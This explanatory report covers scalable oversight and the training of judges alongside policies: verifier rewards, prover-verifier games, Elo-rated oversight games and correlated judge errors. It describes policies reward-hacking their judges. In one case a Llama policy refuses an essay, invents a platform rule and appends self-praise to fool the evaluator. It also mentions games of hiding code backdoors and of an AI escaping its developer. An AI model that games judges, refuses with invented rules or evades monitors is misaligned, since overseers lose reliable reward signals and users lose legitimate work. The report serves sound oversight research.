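Checking a mathematical proof is harder to automate than checking a date or running a program. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with mathematicians, who scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score. With s for the expert's score and s′ for the verifier's prediction, the basic reward was

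1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right score, even if it invented the faults it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults were real. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed equally accurate.

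The proof generator also had to assess its own work. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score was high only if the generator predicted the verifier's score and described real faults, so the generator scored higher by admitting a mistake than by denying it.

As the generator improved, experts took longer to label its proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many separate reports and the meta-verifier checked the faults they listed. If enough reports gave the same lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed their faults, the proof received that score. If no report contained a confirmed fault, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones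 entirely.

Experts, not the verifier, graded the final competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computing power, with up to 64 checks per proof. The system became very good despite the automatic labels, but Shao and colleagues don't report how often those labels agreed with experts.

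### How co-training fails

The most serious danger is that the judge and the policy drift away from the truth together. Automatic labelling could cause this, because if every report misses a fault in a proof, the proof is labelled correct and the next verifier learns to accept the fault. If one report has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that 32 separate reports all miss it is 0.9³², or about 3%. If the chance per report is 0.1%, all 32 miss it about 97% of the time. Extra reports therefore help mainly with faults that the verifier already detects some of the time.

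None of the prover-verifier experiments tests for joint drift, because all of them kept true labels. The nearest evidence is Zhou's experiment, where a model trained on its own verdicts approved more of its answers without becoming more accurate. *RLAC* made the outside check useless by replacing its verdicts with random ones, and the share of correct facts fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after.

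A judge may also learn stylistic cues instead of errors. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier can do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution. Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to guessing by the last.

With a reward that followed the theory more closely, the two styles remained easy to distinguish throughout, and sneaky provers needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1. The reward that favoured convincing solutions probably worked better because it pushed both provers towards solutions the verifier scored highly, so they had to write in similar ways.

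The prover and verifier can also cycle through the same exploits. The verifier learns to reject one exploit, the prover switches to another, and the verifier forgets the first while learning the second. Anil and colleagues' verifier fluctuated in a way that is consistent with this, but they didn't check whether old exploits had returned. The usual protection is to keep old solutions in the training data. Kirchner and colleagues gave every earlier round an equal share. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, which made little difference over their two rounds. After five rounds of doubling, however, the original solutions would make up only 1 part in 63 of the data.

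Finally, the judge can become so strict that the policy stops learning. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this begin in a verifier trained alone and in their version of debate. They trained each model only on examples where the verifier had reached the right verdict. A verifier that rejects 80% of programs, whether faulty or good, correctly judges 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the good ones, so four-fifths of its training examples are rejections. The verifier began with a low acceptance rate, and training lowered it further.

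Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true label during training, and doing so less often as training went on, fixed most of this and improved the worst-case performance of every game. Rewards based on relative scores, like V′, also give some protection, because a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. They can't help if the judge gives every answer the same score.

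### What remains without ground truth

Every one of these systems gets information about correctness from outside the game.

| System | Source of truth | Where training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Known labels | Verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Known final answers | Verifier and both provers |
| Kim and Lee | Known final answers | Solver, verifier and both translators |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Human-written programs and test cases | Verifier |
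| *RLAC* | Wikipedia or test runs | Generator and critic |
| Shao and colleagues | Expert scores, then automatic labels | Verifier and meta-verifier |

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover's role is a poor substitute for known answers. If a developer labeled every sneaky solution wrong and every helpful one right, some labels could be incorrect because a prover may not follow its role. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, she soon ignored the instruction. Labels based on role would also teach the verifier to rely on stylistic cues it should ignore.

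One option is to play the game on problems with known answers and hope that the model keeps writing checkable solutions in other work. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, because they used only one kind of problem. Labels on school mathematics can't be used to reward a legal argument, but training with them might teach a model to write arguments that a weaker judge can follow. This is one possible reply to Kenton and colleagues' point that a developer with labels would use them as the reward.

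*RLAC* also suggests looking for parts of an answer that can be checked even if the whole can't. For example, a program can test whether a research summary quotes its sources accurately, but not whether it draws the right conclusion from them. The critic would then improve the quotations, and an ordinary judge would assess the conclusion.

The method of Shao and colleagues comes closest to working without new labels, but it started with labels from experts. It also depends on faults being easier to confirm than to find. That is plausible for a proof, where someone can point to the faulty step, but much less clear for a forecast or a business strategy, where two experts may disagree about whether something is a fault.

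### What co-training costs in the example run

Suppose the developer plays five rounds of 1,000 steps and restarts the solver each time, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Half the answers train the sneaky role. The trained judge gives a numerical score, so it reads each answer once instead of voting eight times. Before each round, the judge trains for four passes on 20,000 labelled answers, and each pass takes about as much compute as reading those answers three times.

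| | Fixed judge | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 512,000 | 2,560,000 |
| Helpful answers behind the final solver | 512,000 | 256,000 |
| Judge readings | 4,096,000 | 2,560,000 |
| Cost of judging | $3,800 | $2,400 |
| Cost of training the judge | $0 | $1,100 |
| Answers whose correctness affects the solver's reward | 0 | 2,560,000 |

The judge uses slightly less compute than before, but the solver has to write five times as many answers. Whether the method is feasible depends on how the labels in the last row are produced. If a program can compare final answers, labeling takes almost no time. If people have to do it at 15 minutes per label, it would take 640,000 hours.

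A developer without such a program could use its labels only to train the judge, and reward the solver with the judge's score. With 2,000 labels in each of four updates, this takes 2,000 hours, the same as the refreshes. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of this in which they trained the verifier on known answers and left out the sneaky role. The solver generally took longer to start exploiting the verifier in later rounds, though one size of verifier sometimes got worse. In their pilot, people did not clearly get better at judging the solutions.

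Memory is a smaller problem. Training a model with a common optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with about 2 bytes to run it, so a judge with eight billion parameters needs roughly 128 gigabytes instead of 16. Because the two models train in turns, the developer can store one while the other trains. Shao and colleagues went further and used successive versions of one model as both policy and judge.

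Changing the judge also removes the fixed standard for comparing checkpoints. The developer can replace it by saving every judge and solver and having each judge score each solver. With five of each and the 500 reserved problems, this takes 12,500 readings and costs about $12. If an earlier judge rejected some of the first solver's wrong answers and the newest judge accepts them, an old exploit has returned.

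The grid covers only exploits that the saved solvers already use. To look for others, the developer can freeze the final judge and train a new sneaky solver against it for another 1,000 steps, which adds about $480 in judging costs. The grid needs 2,500 labelled answers, which take 625 hours of expert time if no program can check them. The new solver's winning answers also need labels to confirm that they are wrong.

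## Using a stronger judge as the policy grows

A developer can replace the judge with a stronger one, and replace it again when the policy catches up. Unlike co-training, which trains the judge on the policy's outputs, this needs no labels for training the judge. But the developer has to trust the new judge, and has fewer ways to check it as the problems get harder.

### Ways to strengthen a judge

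| Change | How it could help | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | It can find mistakes that a smaller one misses | That it uses the extra ability to judge correctly |
| More reasoning before each verdict | The judge can work through an answer instead of reacting to its appearance | That the reasoning tests the answer instead of repeating the policy's argument |
| Several different judges | A wrong answer has to fool most of them | That they make different mistakes |
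| Tools, such as a search engine | A program settles some of the facts | That the judge checks the facts that matter, and that the policy can't affect what the tool returns |
| The last generation's policy | It is almost as capable as the new policy | That its own training left it honest |

A larger judge seems to limit the damage. In each family Wang tested, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But none of the 12 pairings detectably raised the policy's accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points.

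A judge can use extra reasoning to solve the problem before it sees the policy's answer. Zhou used such a judge to reward a Gemma policy on school mathematics, and the judge's false positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. The policy's accuracy also barely changed. This method requires a judge that can solve the problems, which a developer may no longer have once the policy has outgrown its judge.

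Kenton and colleagues expect developers of the most capable models to use the last generation's policy as the judge. This stops the capability gap between policy and judge from growing with each generation but doesn't close it. If the old policy learned to write an exploit because its own judge approved it, the old policy may approve the same exploit when it becomes the judge.

### Overseers that improve with the agent

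An older proposal, iterated amplification (Christiano and colleagues, 2018), makes the overseer stronger than the agent by letting the overseer use the agent's help. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current agent and combines the replies. The agent learns to produce the combined answer directly, then helps the person with harder questions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) groups this with other proposals in which each system helps to oversee a stronger one.

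For each citation in a long research summary, for example, the person could ask a separate copy whether the source supports the sentence that cites it, so no copy has to be able to judge the whole summary.

The method assumes that hard questions split into parts the current agent can handle, and that its mistakes on the parts don't accumulate. If a verdict depends on 40 replies, each right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all 40 will be right only 67% of the time. Copies of one agent also share all its systematic errors, so their mistakes aren't independent, and asking more copies doesn't correct those errors.

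### Policies trained against judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether more reasoning makes a judge harder to hack. The tasks were general instructions with no single right answer, such as writing a short essay. They treated a larger model's scores as correct, using gpt-oss-120b to rate answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores. The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and those with reasoning had 1.7 to 8 billion. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

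Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up hacking it severely. The judge's scores climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while the larger evaluator's scores fell. A larger judge delayed the hacking and let the evaluator's scores peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The evaluator's scores also kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

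Liu and colleagues then read the answers of a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. One user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused and wrote that the platform's rules forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, followed by praise for the refusal and a made-up rule banning this exact request. The evaluator accepted the rule and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

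The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't do as well there. The evaluator's instructions already told it to look for answers designed to win a high score, and more specific warnings made no difference.

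A developer comparing the training judge with a stronger one would have seen both scores rise and concluded that the policy was improving. A short trial would also have been misleading, because the sharpest rise came late in training.

### What made the reasoning judges different

The judges' agreement with the evaluator on ordinary answers doesn't explain the results. The table gives this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

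| Judge | Agreement with the evaluator | Evaluator's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacked |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the evaluator | 89.7 | Hacked |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the evaluator | 89.3 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Hacked |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the evaluator | 85.9 | High scores |
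| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 85.1 | Hacked |

The two 4B judges differed by less than a point but led to opposite results. The successful judges had all first learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this detailed supervision made them more effective.

It may also have given them the evaluator's weaknesses. If so, when the policy found a bad answer that the small judge scored highly, the evaluator would score it highly too. The Llama policy's invented rules fit this explanation. Because the experiment treats the evaluator's score as the truth, it can't show how much of the improvement was real.

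The same doubt applies to the finding that longer reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges that wrote an average of 43, 200, or 982 tokens before scoring, and the evaluator preferred policies trained against the judges that wrote more.

To tell whether a new judge is better, a developer therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from a similar model. The 500 labelled problems set aside in the example run would work if their labels are reliable.

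### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels and colleagues study how much a stronger overseer gains by treating oversight as a game. An overseer tries to catch a model that is trying to get past it, and each gets an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If the overseer is rated G and the other model H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

If the overseen model is rated 100 points higher than the overseer, the overseer wins 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 36%, of the time. With a 400-point gap, it wins 1 time in 11.

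These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability before levelling off. The slope of the rising part shows how much skill a model gains in each role as its general ability grows.

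In debates on three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This supports using a stronger judge as the policy grows. On the fourth set, neither judges nor debaters improved much with capability.

In a second game, one model hid a backdoor in a program and another had to spot it. Here the attacker gained more from general ability, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their backdoors were no harder to detect.

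The other two games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion, and a wargame in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it. The overseer gained more from general ability in both. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive but didn't train them against the overseer in any of the four games, so a trained policy could be much better at deceiving.

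### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model is too weak to oversee a very capable one, a developer could use a chain of models. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that the chain succeeds by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds.

Suppose the gap in general ability is 400 points, and each point of ability adds one point of skill in either role. The table compares a game in which equally capable players are evenly matched with one in which the overseer has a 300-point advantage at equal ability.

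| Links | Gap per link | Success if evenly matched | Success with a 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 33% |

With the advantage and two links, each overseer is effectively 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so the chance that both win is 41%. Four links make each step easier but add more chances to fail. When the players are evenly matched, every extra link makes success less likely.

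Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their four games to find the best number of links for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The chance of success fell further as the gap grew.

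These figures depend on strong assumptions. The models in the experiments spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a gap of 400 requires extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that a model remains a trustworthy overseer once it has passed one test.

Multiplying the links' chances of success assumes that the links are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound or partly cancel. In the two-link example, the chance that both links succeed is 41% if they are independent. If the same strengths and weaknesses decided both links, the overseers would win both or lose both, and the chance would be 64%. But if a model passed the first test with an unnoticed flaw that cut its chance of catching the next model to 40%, the chain would succeed only 26% of the time.

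### Whether better models make the same mistakes

A more capable judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Several studies suggest that this problem grows as models improve.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models gave more similar answers, even after accounting for the similarity their accuracy would produce by chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since a good model may prefer the wrong answer that is closest to the right one.

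Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
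|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The 5 open-weight models and 6 frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges came from different companies, yet they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still the most accurate on these questions. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a panel for its independence alone.

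Correlation matters most when a developer requires two judges to agree before rewarding an answer. Suppose each accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.56, both would accept about 6%. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, at which both would accept 1.6%. Pairing different kinds of judges could be worthwhile even if one is weaker, provided it doesn't reject too many good answers.

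Low correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on questions that a vulnerable group of judges tended to get wrong, the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority had become less reliable. And if every judge makes the same error, the judges won't disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that judges' scores alone can't reveal such an error without further assumptions, so the developer needs outside evidence.

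These studies compare models on fixed questions and don't track how the policy's and judge's errors change during training, when the policy is pushed toward answers that the judge gets wrong. Zhou's experiment with a Gemma policy comes closer. The policy trained on its own verdicts, and a Qwen judge not used in training then evaluated its answers. In two runs where hacking occurred, the share of wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted rose from about 35% to 62% and 64%. In a run without hacking, it fell slightly.

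### Whether extra compute favours the policy or the judge

A developer with more computing power can use it to strengthen the judge, but a longer training run also gives the policy more attempts to fool that judge. The closest measurements of this balance come from a different problem. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks that add a short string to a text so that a model misclassifies it. The defender trained the model on examples of such attacks. At every model size tested, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually need less compute than attack.

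*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on these defences for one family of small models. The compute needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew roughly as the model's size to the power of 0.6 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much compute for its defence, which would be a smaller share of its total training compute.

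Both results give some reason to expect larger judges to be easier to defend. But in these experiments the defender trained against the attacks, which a developer who only installs a larger judge doesn't do. Howe and colleagues found that size alone didn't reliably make a model more robust.

### What a stronger judge costs in the example run

If the stronger judge costs ten times as much per reading, having it read all 512,000 answers eight times would cost the same as about 41 million readings by the original judge. The developer can reduce the cost by collecting fewer votes per answer or by using the stronger judge on only some answers.

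| Arrangement | Readings by the original judge | Readings by the strong judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, eight votes | 4,096,000 | 0 | $3,800 |
| Strong judge, eight votes | 0 | 4,096,000 | $38,000 |
| Strong judge, one vote | 0 | 512,000 | $4,800 |
| Original judge, plus one strong vote on a random 5% | 4,096,000 | 25,600 | $4,100 |
| Original judge, plus one strong vote on accepted answers | 4,096,000 | 297,000 | $6,600 |

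The last row assumes that the original judge accepts 58% of answers throughout. If hacking increased that share, the cost would rise too.

A single vote from the strong judge looks like good value, since extra votes don't correct systematic errors. But it makes each reward noisier, which could slow learning. If the judge reports probabilities, the developer can avoid some of that noise. Liu and colleagues got a graded reward from one reading by averaging the ten possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge assigned to it.

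A stronger judge could also cost more than its price per reading suggests, because training has to wait for the judge's rewards. Liu and colleagues used as many graphics processors to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy.

Using the strong judge on a random 5% of answers adds only about $240. That would give about 26 extra verdicts per step to compare with the original judge's, which is enough for monitoring but wouldn't do much to discourage hacking. Suppose the strong judge rejects every exploit and agrees with the original judge about honest work. Then, as with a critic that exposes exploits, honest play earns more reward only if the strong judge checks more than 39% of answers. On problems the solver can't solve, where an honest attempt earns 0.10, it would have to check almost 90%. At that rate, using one strong vote on every answer costs less than keeping both judges.

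Another option is to call the strong judge only when the original one is unsure. This saves money but misses the exploits that the original judge confidently accepts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a cheaper kind of specialised judge and found only small gains from combining them this way. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. A developer who can afford only some strong verdicts should therefore choose which answers to send to the strong judge as they would for a refresh, taking most from the highly rewarded answers and some at random.
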